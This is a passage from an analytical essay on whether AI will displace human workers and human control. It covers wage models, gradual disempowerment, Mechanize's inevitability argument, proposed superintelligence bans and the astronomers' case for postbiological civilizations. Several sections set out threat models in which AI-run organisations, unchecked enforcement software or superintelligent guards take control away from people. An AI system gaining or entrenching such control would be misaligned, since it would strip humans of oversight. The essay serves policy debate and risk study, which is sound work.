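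Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing. Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work, so that cost would cap wages. Wages would become a tiny share of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second. At the top of that range, eight billion people could perform 8 × 10^27 calculations a second. If the world's computers reached 10^30, all wages together could be at most 0.8 percent of total income.

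But the ceiling isn't necessarily low. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI, because people could always fence off an area and work there as they used to. The horses couldn't do this, because they needed land and care that farmers could put to better use. Restrepo acknowledges that people could face the same problem if AIs compete with them for something scarce, such as land.

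Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects exactly that in the long run. He uses a standard formula in which output is

*A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*,

where *L* is labour (including AI workers), *K* is equipment, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1 and show how much each input matters. If labour and equipment both grow *m*-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of *m*^(−*c*). With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers and equipment would halve wages, and a millionfold increase would cut them by three-quarters.

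Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doubts it can forever, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Even if wages fell that low, he points out, people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

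### Where the comparison with horses fails

*What about the horses* argues that people will do better than horses did, partly because AI's advantage over people varies so much between tasks. An AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, which leaves room for people to specialise, whereas engines were about equally superior to horses at everything. This variation protects people less than it seems to. In the ploughing example, the tractor's advantage was twice as large in one task as in the other, but horses were still replaced because factories could keep making tractors. One commenter estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting up another AI takes about 20 minutes.

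People, unlike horses, can also learn to use new machines. That difference matters as long as a person with a machine gets more done than the machine alone. People who grow rich from AI might also spend their money on things they want from other people, such as live music, sport or a waiter's attention, but this might not provide enough jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that we still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer of them, and that no "iron law of economics" ensures a job for everyone who wants one.

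The most important difference between horses and people is that horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. American farmers used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, and only 5 million by 1960. The horses couldn't prevent this, but people who own farmland can refuse to sell it. In Restrepo's model, the total income from wages and land rises even if land is scarce, so people as a group would not become poorer. But a tenant with no savings gets none of the income from land, and is in much the same position as the horse unless the law gives him a share.

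### How long owners and voters could stay in charge

Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect people's power for long. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose control without a violent revolution and still live comfortably afterwards. The people who overtook them were also human and had little reason to take all their land.

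Owners can even lose control while getting richer. Suppose people own half the economy and live off part of the returns, so their wealth grows by 3 percent a year. The other half belongs to organisations run by AI that nobody really controls, and it grows by 5 percent a year because they reinvest everything. After a century people would be 19 times richer but would own only 13 percent of the economy, and after three centuries only 0.3 percent. This could not happen if people owned and controlled all the organisations, so the risk depends largely on whether the law lets machines, or companies with no human in charge, own property.

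Duvenaud expects the early period to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A family living on one acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seem to deserve them more. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small income forever. If the economy grew a millionfold, a millionth of it would equal everything the world produces today. Keeping people comfortable would be very cheap, but they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever was in charge, or on laws they could no longer enforce.

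Voters could use taxes to pay everyone a basic income. Pensioners show that people can benefit from politics without working, though workers may support them partly because most have parents and expect to retire themselves. Duvenaud worries that if everyone lived on such payments, politics would turn into a fight over a fixed sum, and many citizens would become full-time activists for their own group. Governments can tolerate protests partly because most people have to go to work. If 30 or 40 percent of the population could block roads all day, he thinks governments would restrict people's freedom so that the state didn't collapse. He concedes that people might instead campaign together for a larger sum.

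Restrepo suggests that governments could also treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns. That would give people a claim as owners, which might be harder to take away than a benefit. But governments could still cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the governor cut it roughly in half in 2016 when the state was short of money.

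### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

Gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen even if every AI does what its owner wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether everyone would lose influence in that case. If a few dozen people controlled the leading states and AI companies, and truthful, superintelligent advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, it is unclear why they would keep competing. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with all the power, which would be terrible for everyone else but would leave humans in charge.

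Clear warnings don't always lead to action, as the response to decades of climate change reports shows. But cutting emissions requires agreement among nearly 200 countries, and a few dozen people should find it easier to agree. The objection is therefore strong for the next few decades. It is weaker over centuries, because each new generation of rulers might leave a little more to its advisers. Duvenaud thinks politicians will defer to AI anyway, since those who pass on its advice will be more effective at first and voters will feel better represented.

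Another proposal is to give every person an AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that this would help a little, but that people are not the only powerful agents. In its example, individuals start with 60 percent of all influence, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. If personal AIs then double what individuals can do, while much larger AI systems make corporations and states ten times as effective, the individuals' share falls to 23 percent. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AIs capable of organising a really effective protest, since the same AIs might be able to organise a coup.

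### Duvenaud's four measures and the mood among developers

Duvenaud proposes that societies track how much influence AI has, oversee and regulate it, help people organize and speak up for themselves, and learn how to steer civilization as a whole. Tracking AI's influence is the easiest to start on, and he told Wiblin about a planned index of how much control people are losing. Steering civilization is closer to a goal than a method, but he suggested that researchers could begin by training a language model only on text written before, say, 1950, and checking how well it predicts what happened next. If it did well, people could use similar models to compare the long-term effects of different policies. He would also like people to take the written principles that guide AIs as seriously as national constitutions.

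All four measures would work better if people adopted them while governments and companies still need humans. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but he insists that this outcome isn't inevitable.

Some of the people building AI have already given up on humans staying in control. Teslo wrote in November 2026 that the resigned laboratory employee who spoke to her was not unusual. In her first three weeks in San Francisco, she found that many people considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes and treated the permanent loss of human jobs almost as a given. Her account is good evidence of the mood in the circles she moved in, though not of what will happen. As she says, their belief "guarantees nothing", because working on a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effect on society. Their belief could still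 influence the outcome, since developers who think people are bound to lose control have little reason to build AI systems that let people take it back.

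## Whether the technology can be refused: Mechanize and the proposed bans

The belief that nobody can stop the machines can also become a reason to help build them. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, made that argument in October 2025 in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They think AI systems that fully replace workers will arrive whatever anyone decides, so people can only hasten them or wait for somebody else to build them.

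The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. If the founders are right, they also strengthen the first step of Sutton's argument. He said only that nobody runs the world, while they think even a serious worldwide effort to stop the technology would only delay it.

### What simultaneous invention shows

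Inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and people often make them soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office describing nearly identical telephones. Barnett and his co-founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

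These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had burned his notes, people would still have had telephones. For the same reason, an engineer who refuses to work on AI today may change very little. But Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and no government tried to stop them, so we can't infer from their case what would have happened if every country had banned telephones.

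The founders' other evidence comes from civilizations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, a concept of zero, and a monarch with officials to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face the same problem end up solving it the same way. They compare this with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but work in much the same way.

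They also cite three restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs censored printers but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door into encrypted messages, but that policy collapsed within five years.

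None of these governments wanted to get rid of the technology, though. The monarchs had plenty of uses for printing, and Britain wanted to keep its machines for itself. Encryption is the closest parallel to AI, because anyone can copy software, and a government could hardly recall an AI model once its developer had published the weights. But one programmer with a laptop can write an encryption program, whereas training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre. That makes it much easier for a government to stop developers from training a new model than to recall a published one.

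### The rule about substitutes

Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample, since many countries have heavily restricted it or given it up. Barnett and his co-founders reply that this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They think a fair test needs a technology with no substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which are vastly more powerful than any alternative. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

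Human cloning is harder for Mechanize to explain, since nobody seems to have done it and it has no close substitute. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. So their final rule is narrower than their stream metaphor suggests. They expect restraint to fail when a technology gives its users "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

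They are confident that AI meets this test, and they use cleaning as an example. A company can give a cleaner better equipment, or it can build a robot that cleans the whole room alone. The cleaner can only be in one room at a time, but a factory can build enough robots for a thousand rooms. This supports the premise missing from Sutton's argument, that people working with machines will eventually lose out to machines working without people.

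Even if the rule is correct, it doesn't follow that people should hurry. *Water Above the Ocean*, which also argues that technology largely shapes society, uses the end of the British Empire as an example. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so all of them would eventually become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, whereas in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Delaying full automation could similarly give people time to change tax systems, write laws and make the machines safer. The founders mention the lives that new medicines could save, which is a good reason not to delay, but they would need to weigh those lives against what people could do with the extra time.

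### Luke Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* calls the founders' view a faith. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users, so he also has a product to sell.

Drago starts with the Aztecs, who knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but didn't use it for transport. Historians often blame the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than to pull carts. He also mentions an ancient Greek device for tracking the heavens, whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

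These examples refute the claim that societies always adopt useful inventions soon after they become possible. They are weaker evidence against a claim about the very long run, since Mexico now uses the wheel. Drago anticipates this reply and objects that "everything spreads eventually" is unfalsifiable, because a defender can always ask for more time. He also says the founders can dismiss any technology that people refused by deciding afterwards that it didn't offer a decisive advantage. That warning is fair, but the rule becomes testable if we judge a technology's advantages before asking whether people refused it.

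Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, and governments subsidised them until they could compete. He wants investors to do the same for AI that helps people do their jobs, including personal AIs trained on what their users know and powerful systems limited to one field. He accepts that substitutes matter and proposes to create one. The strategy is sensible, but it steers the technology rather than refusing it. The comparison is also imperfect, because solar panels could get cheaper for decades without reaching a fixed limit like the cleaner's, while a tool that depends on a person can never work faster than that person allows.

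Drago also asks why anyone needs to recruit for something inevitable. Karl Marx called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt. The founders could answer that they want full automation sooner, or want to make money from it. But if recruiting good engineers makes a real difference to when full automation arrives, so does persuading them to work elsewhere.

Another objection to the founders' view is that one person's decision can matter a great deal. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had treated it as genuine, nuclear war might have followed. Social conditions matter too. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed China much less than Europe because Chinese needs thousands of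 characters. These cases are strong evidence against the founders' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses. They are weaker evidence that a technology might never arrive, because people can try again after most accidents of history.

### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

Intelligent people disagree widely about whether AI will transform society. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle. The first is whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether we could tell if it were. The second is how far ahead it is reasonable to forecast technology. The third is whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

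People have long given confident answers to the last question. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made bad extrapolations too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 percent of people. It has since reached about 92 percent in the United States.

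Fisher and Severini also describe how a forecast can look more solid than it is. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom avoided the older arguments from accelerating progress and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey organisers, and only 31 percent of those invited to take one of the surveys replied. People who already expected powerful AI were probably more likely to attend and to answer. The surveys then recorded their expectations, which the older arguments had partly formed.

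Belief can also change what happens. If a company expects a rival to build superintelligence soon, it has a reason to try to build it first, which gives the rival the same reason. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Similarly, depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Deposit insurance can prevent the run by giving them a reason to leave their money in the bank. A treaty with inspections might give AI developers a reason to hold back, if they trusted it.

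Two of the three questions matter less for a forecast about the next thousand years. Even slow progress could be enough over that time, and after the mathematical results of 2026 it is hard to argue that machines can't do the highest kind of intellectual work. The third question, how competitors will behave, remains uncertain, and people's beliefs can make a real difference to the answer.

### Four technologies that people have restrained

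People have restrained many more technologies than the founders discuss. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas, describes promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases. But neither a list of successes nor the founders' list of failures shows how often restraint succeeds. It is more useful to look closely at a few cases and ask what people gave up.

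The convention banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 and has lasted 51 years. It has no inspectors. Its members meet every five years to review it and, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, rely on non-binding measures to strengthen it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. Most other countries obeyed, but they gave up little by doing so, which fits the founders' rule well. Germs are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that releases them, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

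Editing the genes of human embryos that will become children fits it too. The modern editing method dates from 2012, and dozens of countries forbid its use for this purpose. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The restraint had lasted only six years, but no country has since made the practice routine. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened instead, so they lose little without editing. The loss would be far greater if editing could make children much more intelligent, but that advantage would take decades to appear, as with cloning.

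Geoengineering is a harder case for the rule. Countries could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006. The main alternative, cutting emissions, is much more expensive. No general treaty with inspectors enforces the restraint, which has depended largely on opposition from scientists and others. But most of the benefit lies in the future, and the whole world would share it, so a country that holds back doesn't fall behind a rival that sprays.

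The founders' own test case is nuclear weapons, and the result is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built it too. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could have built them. Enforcement has included inspections, sanctions, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. Forgoing the bomb was risky for countries with dangerous neighbours, though American protection partly reduced the risk for several of them. Governments can therefore limit even a technology that offers an overwhelming military advantage, but they began only after it existed and have not eliminated it.

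In none of the four cases did everyone refuse a technology that would quickly give its owner an overwhelming advantage. The cases are therefore consistent with the founders' narrow rule, though four is a small sample. The oldest of these agreements has lasted only 56 years, and a thousand-year ban would have to last about eighteen times as long.

Other bans fit the rule more obviously. Morrison (2025) mentions asbestos and leaded petrol, which its last users gave up in 2021. Both had good substitutes by the time governments banned them.

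AI might differ from all of these because whether countries can refuse superintelligence depends heavily on how dangerous they think it is. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that kills everyone offers no advantage to anyone, including the country that builds it. If political leaders became sure of this, the founders' rule would no longer apply, since countries would have no reason to compete. But if leaders thought there was a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of ruling the world, some might take the gamble.

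The sacrifice involved in obeying a ban also depends on how much it covers. Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and would allow some medical AI under supervision. By the reasoning of Mechanize's founders, these partial substitutes for superintelligence should make a ban easier to accept. But they would be much less satisfactory to a government that thought its rival was secretly building superintelligence.

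### Whether the bans mean "never" or "not yet"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published on the book's website, would forbid countries to develop superintelligence or to do anything that brings it materially closer. A new international agency would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An executive council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve inspections by majority vote.

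Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, countries could sabotage an illegal project through computer networks or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

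The draft has "unlimited duration", but its preamble aims to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", and the two men leave room for countries to agree later on how AI development could continue. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they answer no, because they expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI or that some rogue group will evade the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be wrong, because humanity's descendants should be free to become what they wish. *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on the book's website, asks for a ban lasting "a long period of time".

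MIRI's other documents are consistent with this. Its governance team drew up *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the word "Premature" in the title suggests that there could be a right time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that agreement predicts catastrophe from superintelligence built "using present methods".

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has a much wider group of supporters. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released it in October 2025, and it had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They want a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold. One signatory, in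 *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, understood this as a call not to build superintelligence for now.

| Proposal | Stated duration | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty | Unlimited, but aimed at "present conditions" | A later agreement; its authors hope much smarter humans will make superintelligence safe |
| MIRI's model agreement | A postponement | Adequate measures against the danger |
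| Statement on Superintelligence | Until two conditions hold | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

So all three mean "not yet", although the conditions could be hard to meet. Scientists might never reach a broad consensus that anyone can control something far more intelligent than they are, and the public might prefer to go without it. The postponement could then last for centuries without anyone choosing a permanent ban.

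Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty banning superintelligence with no end date, but seem to favour building it eventually. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of leaving this out of their book, and quotes the claim in a 2024 MIRI report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". This may be a fair criticism of the book, but Yudkowsky and Soares are quite open about their hopes on its website.

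Their plan for ending the ban is to use biotechnology to make some people far more intelligent, so that they can solve the AI safety problem on the first attempt. That could take decades, especially if it starts with embryos. It might also require governments to relax their restraint on editing embryos.

The leading advocates of a ban therefore don't dispute that minds smarter than ours will probably exist one day. They write that time will "most likely drag humanity into the future" one way or another. They disagree with Mechanize's founders about whether a delay is worth having and whether people could use it to get a better result.

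### What a lasting refusal would need

A ban that only has to last a few decades can rely on the size of data centres. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. The chips need so much electricity that their power lines are hard to hide, so governments could probably find every relevant site.

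This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 H100 chips to train. 16 chips could do the job in the same time if algorithms became 6,250 times as efficient, which takes between 12 and 13 doublings. If efficiency doubled every year, the treaty's limit would be too high after about 13 years. If a ban on research slowed this to one doubling every 20 years, the limit would last about 250 years, and at one doubling a century, about 1,260 years. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would have to inspect ordinary office computers.

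A lasting ban would therefore have to control research as well as chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty does restrict research, but an idea is much harder to find than a data centre, because a mathematician can have one without any large equipment. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". A worldwide collapse of learning could also do it, as happened on a smaller scale when the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete was lost, but nobody would choose that as a policy.

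The ban would also have to work everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can count as a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, because a tenth is unlikely to end the world, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might. Even a small yearly chance of failure would add up over thousands of years.

Success could weaken the ban. Each generation would have to give up enormous benefits to avoid a disaster that no living person had seen. Parents who have never met a child with polio can find it hard to see why vaccination matters, even though photographs of the disease exist. After 500 years without a disaster, many people might think the danger was a superstition of their ancestors.

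### Singletons, lock-in and the problem of the guards

As long as countries compete, some governments will probably be tempted to break the ban. The Tokugawa rulers of Japan restricted contact with the outside world from the 1630s and kept the country mostly at peace for over two centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853 with better guns, and the policy soon collapsed. Japan's rulers could limit what their own people did, but they had no control over what Americans invented. A worldwide ban enforced by a singleton would not have this weakness, because the singleton would have no rivals outside its reach. It could be a democratic world government or a treaty organisation that countries could not defy, and would not have to be a dictator.

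Tomasik's claim that competition is unstable and a singleton is stable bears on whether such a ban could last. If two gamblers with limited money keep betting against each other, one will eventually win everything and the game will end. The struggle between countries could end the same way, and nobody would be left to restart it unless the winner split into new rivals.

But human empires do split. Rome had no equal in the Mediterranean for centuries, yet its generals kept fighting one another for the throne. The reprogrammable servants in Tomasik's argument would remove that danger, but only for a ruler that was a machine. Tomasik also notes that the United States didn't destroy the Soviet Union during the several years after 1945 when it had the only nuclear weapons. It lost that monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. He thinks AI would allow so much more surveillance that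 a country could keep such a monopoly without going to war. He adds that a singleton could break down if it is only an agreement between factions that still disagree. A treaty organisation would be this kind of singleton.

The stability Tomasik describes therefore comes largely from machines. A singleton run by people would have officials who take bribes, leaders who die, and successors who want something different. It might last a long time, but no human government has ever enforced one rule across the whole world for even a century.

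If the singleton did last, a ban that nobody could lift would be a case of lock-in, in which institutions or values are fixed for a very long time and later generations cannot change them. If scientists in 2500 found a safe way to build superintelligence, the ban would still stop them, and people might go on dying of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. An authority that can inspect every laboratory could also use its inspectors to find political opponents. The draft treaty guards against some abuses by requiring a review of every use of force. But any member could block a change to the treaty's main articles, so a single government could keep the ban in place even if all the others wanted to end it.

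Enforcers of a ban would have strong reasons to use AI. They would have to examine satellite pictures, chip sales, electricity use and scientific papers from around the world for centuries without a long lapse. Software no more capable than today's could do much of this, and it would pose almost no threat if people made the decisions. If the ban worked, cheats would not have much better AI than the inspectors did. But people might gradually stop checking the software's conclusions. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people will lose control of other institutions in the same way.

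A superintelligent guard would be more reliable, but building one would break the ban. It would also be hard to decide who could switch it off. If a committee could, anyone who captured the committee could end the ban. If nobody could, a machine would already control what people were allowed to invent. People might be free in every other way and glad to have the guard, but they would have lost the power the ban was meant to protect.

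Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid this problem because they want the ban to last only until smarter people can take over the work. Human inspectors have helped limit nuclear weapons for more than half a century, despite some serious failures. A ban on superintelligence would need a better record, but it might not need to last longer than that.

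## The astronomers' argument: Steven Dick and Martin Rees

If intelligent life has arisen on many planets, other civilizations may have had to decide billions of years ago whether to build superintelligence. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick and the astronomer Martin Rees think that most civilizations older than ours have probably become machines by now. If they are right, the replacement of biological intelligence on Earth would be one case of a general pattern. But nobody has observed another civilization, so both men have to reason from ours.

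### The Intelligence Principle

In 2003 Dick argued that the effort to keep and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". He called this the Intelligence Principle. He argues that knowledge gives a society an advantage over its competitors, so any society that can become more intelligent will do so or suffer for refusing. Genetic engineering could help for a while, but he thinks the structure of the brain limits how far it can go, so he expects the process to lead to AI.

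The principle matters for the whole universe only if other civilizations have had enough time. Dick estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took 5 billion years to evolve, the first civilizations could be 7.5 billion years old, and those in our galaxy 4 to 5 billion. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury reach a similar conclusion from the ages of planets. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, they cite a calculation that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 6.4 billion years old, almost 2 billion years older than Earth.

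The argument also depends on how long civilizations last. Ours has had radio for a little over a century, so we know only that a technological civilization can survive for about that long. Dick thinks a civilization that lasts less than 100 years will stay biological, one that lasts between 100 and 1,000 years may consist of hybrids of people and machines, and one that lasts longer will almost certainly be postbiological. He concludes that if the biological stage takes 1,000 years and civilizations last a billion, only one civilization in a million is biological at any given time.

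### Most civilizations now and most civilizations ever

Dick's figure assumes that civilizations typically survive for a billion years. Suppose instead that 999 out of every 1,000 die out after 1,000 years, while still biological, and that the remaining one becomes a machine civilization and lasts a billion years. Together, the thousand civilizations spend a million years as biological beings and a billion as machines. A civilization picked at random from those existing today would be a machine civilization about 99.9 percent of the time, even though 99.9 percent of all civilizations died out before becoming machines. For the same reason, long-stay patients can fill most of a hospital's beds even if most patients go home the next day.

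So Dick could be right that we live in a postbiological universe even if a civilization like ours has only a small chance of becoming postbiological. His argument is about what the oldest civilizations are probably like. To apply it to our own future, we would also need to know how many young civilizations survive, which nobody knows.

Dick's third premise is that cultural evolution produces something far beyond biological intelligence. He acknowledges that this premise is weak because there is no accepted theory of how culture evolves, even on Earth, so he has to extrapolate from current trends. He also accepts that forecasters such as Moravec may underestimate moral objections to replacing our species, though he expects those objections to weaken over time.

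A civilization might also last for a million years by limiting its machines' intelligence. Dick quotes a 1966 book by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who argued that any society that built highly intelligent machines must resign itself to their rule. They thought a society could avoid this only by making its machines much less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroying the machines or wiping their memories. The Intelligence Principle implies that few societies would do this for long, but we know of no society that has tried.

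### Rees's "thin sliver"

Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, described the same idea in an interview with Matt Warren, *Aliens, very strange universes and Brexit*. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to develop from the first simple organisms to a technological civilization. Rees thinks machines will quite likely take over within a few centuries and then have billions of years ahead of them. That would make the age of organic intelligence a "thin sliver" between early life and the era of machines. On a 10-kilometre line representing 10 billion years, the roughly 10,000 years since people began farming would take up one centimetre.

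In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), Rees argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of brains, as Hinton's comparison also suggests, and that computers have no such limits. His other reasons concern space, where he expects machines to do most of their building and thinking.

One of these is travel time. Rees points out in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015) that a journey beyond the nearest stars would take longer than a human lifetime. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, more than 170 times the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, travelling 100 light years would take 10,000 years. A machine could switch itself off for most of the trip, but Rees allows that the travellers might be organic creatures who had conquered death or learned to hibernate. The distances therefore rule out people like us, but not all biological life.

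He also thinks machines would be more at home in a vacuum than we are. They need no air or liquid water, and they might prefer weightlessness for building very large structures. Ćirković and Bradbury add a reason from physics. The largest number of bits a computer can process with an amount of energy *E* is

*E* / (*kT* ln 2),

where *T* is its temperature above absolute zero and *k* is a constant of nature. The colder the computer, the further its energy goes. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space far from any star, the limit is about 110 times as high as at room temperature. They therefore expect advanced civilizations to drift towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy.

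This formula leaves out a disadvantage of cold. A computer in a vacuum can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and a surface radiates heat in proportion to *T*⁴. A computer cooled from 300 to 30 degrees above absolute zero would need only a tenth as much energy for each operation, but a radiator of the same size would get rid of only one ten-thousandth as much heat, so the computer could perform only a thousandth as many operations a second. Deep space therefore suits machines that are very large or can run slowly.

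Rees's last reason is how long the future is. In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, he notes that the Sun is less than halfway through its life and that the cosmos will last far longer, perhaps forever. BBVA OpenMind's *Interstellar travel and post humans* puts the Sun's end six billion years away and predicts that any creatures who witness it will be as different from us as we are from a bug. Earth will become unfit for plants long before that unless someone intervenes. Biological minds will then have to leave, engineer the planet or die out, while machines could carry on.

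This is an advantage for machines, but it comes much too late to explain the takeover Rees expects within centuries. A long future allows time for replacement but doesn't cause it. Creatures that evolved for six billion years could also be very different from us and still have biological brains.

Rees told the Academy of Achievement that a catastrophe could prevent a post-human future, but that he thinks it more plausible that people will stay on Earth as humans while life spreads beyond it. Machines could then do nearly all the thinking in the galaxy while people still governed Earth. How long people kept governing it might depend on whether the machines wanted anything there.

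He also separates the forecast from the question of whether to welcome it. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that a future of machines without any inner life would be bleak, but that we should welcome the machines' dominance if they are conscious. The first claim seems right to me, but the second goes too far, because conscious machines could be miserable or cruel.

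### De Visscher's simulated galaxies

The usual way to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy is the Drake equation, named after the radio astronomer Frank Drake:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n* × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*𝒸 × *L*.

Here *N* is the number of civilizations we could detect now, and *R* is the number of stars that form each year. The next two factors are the fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The three after that are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. *L* is how long such a civilization lasts. If civilizations last a thousand times longer, there are a thousand times as many of them at any moment.

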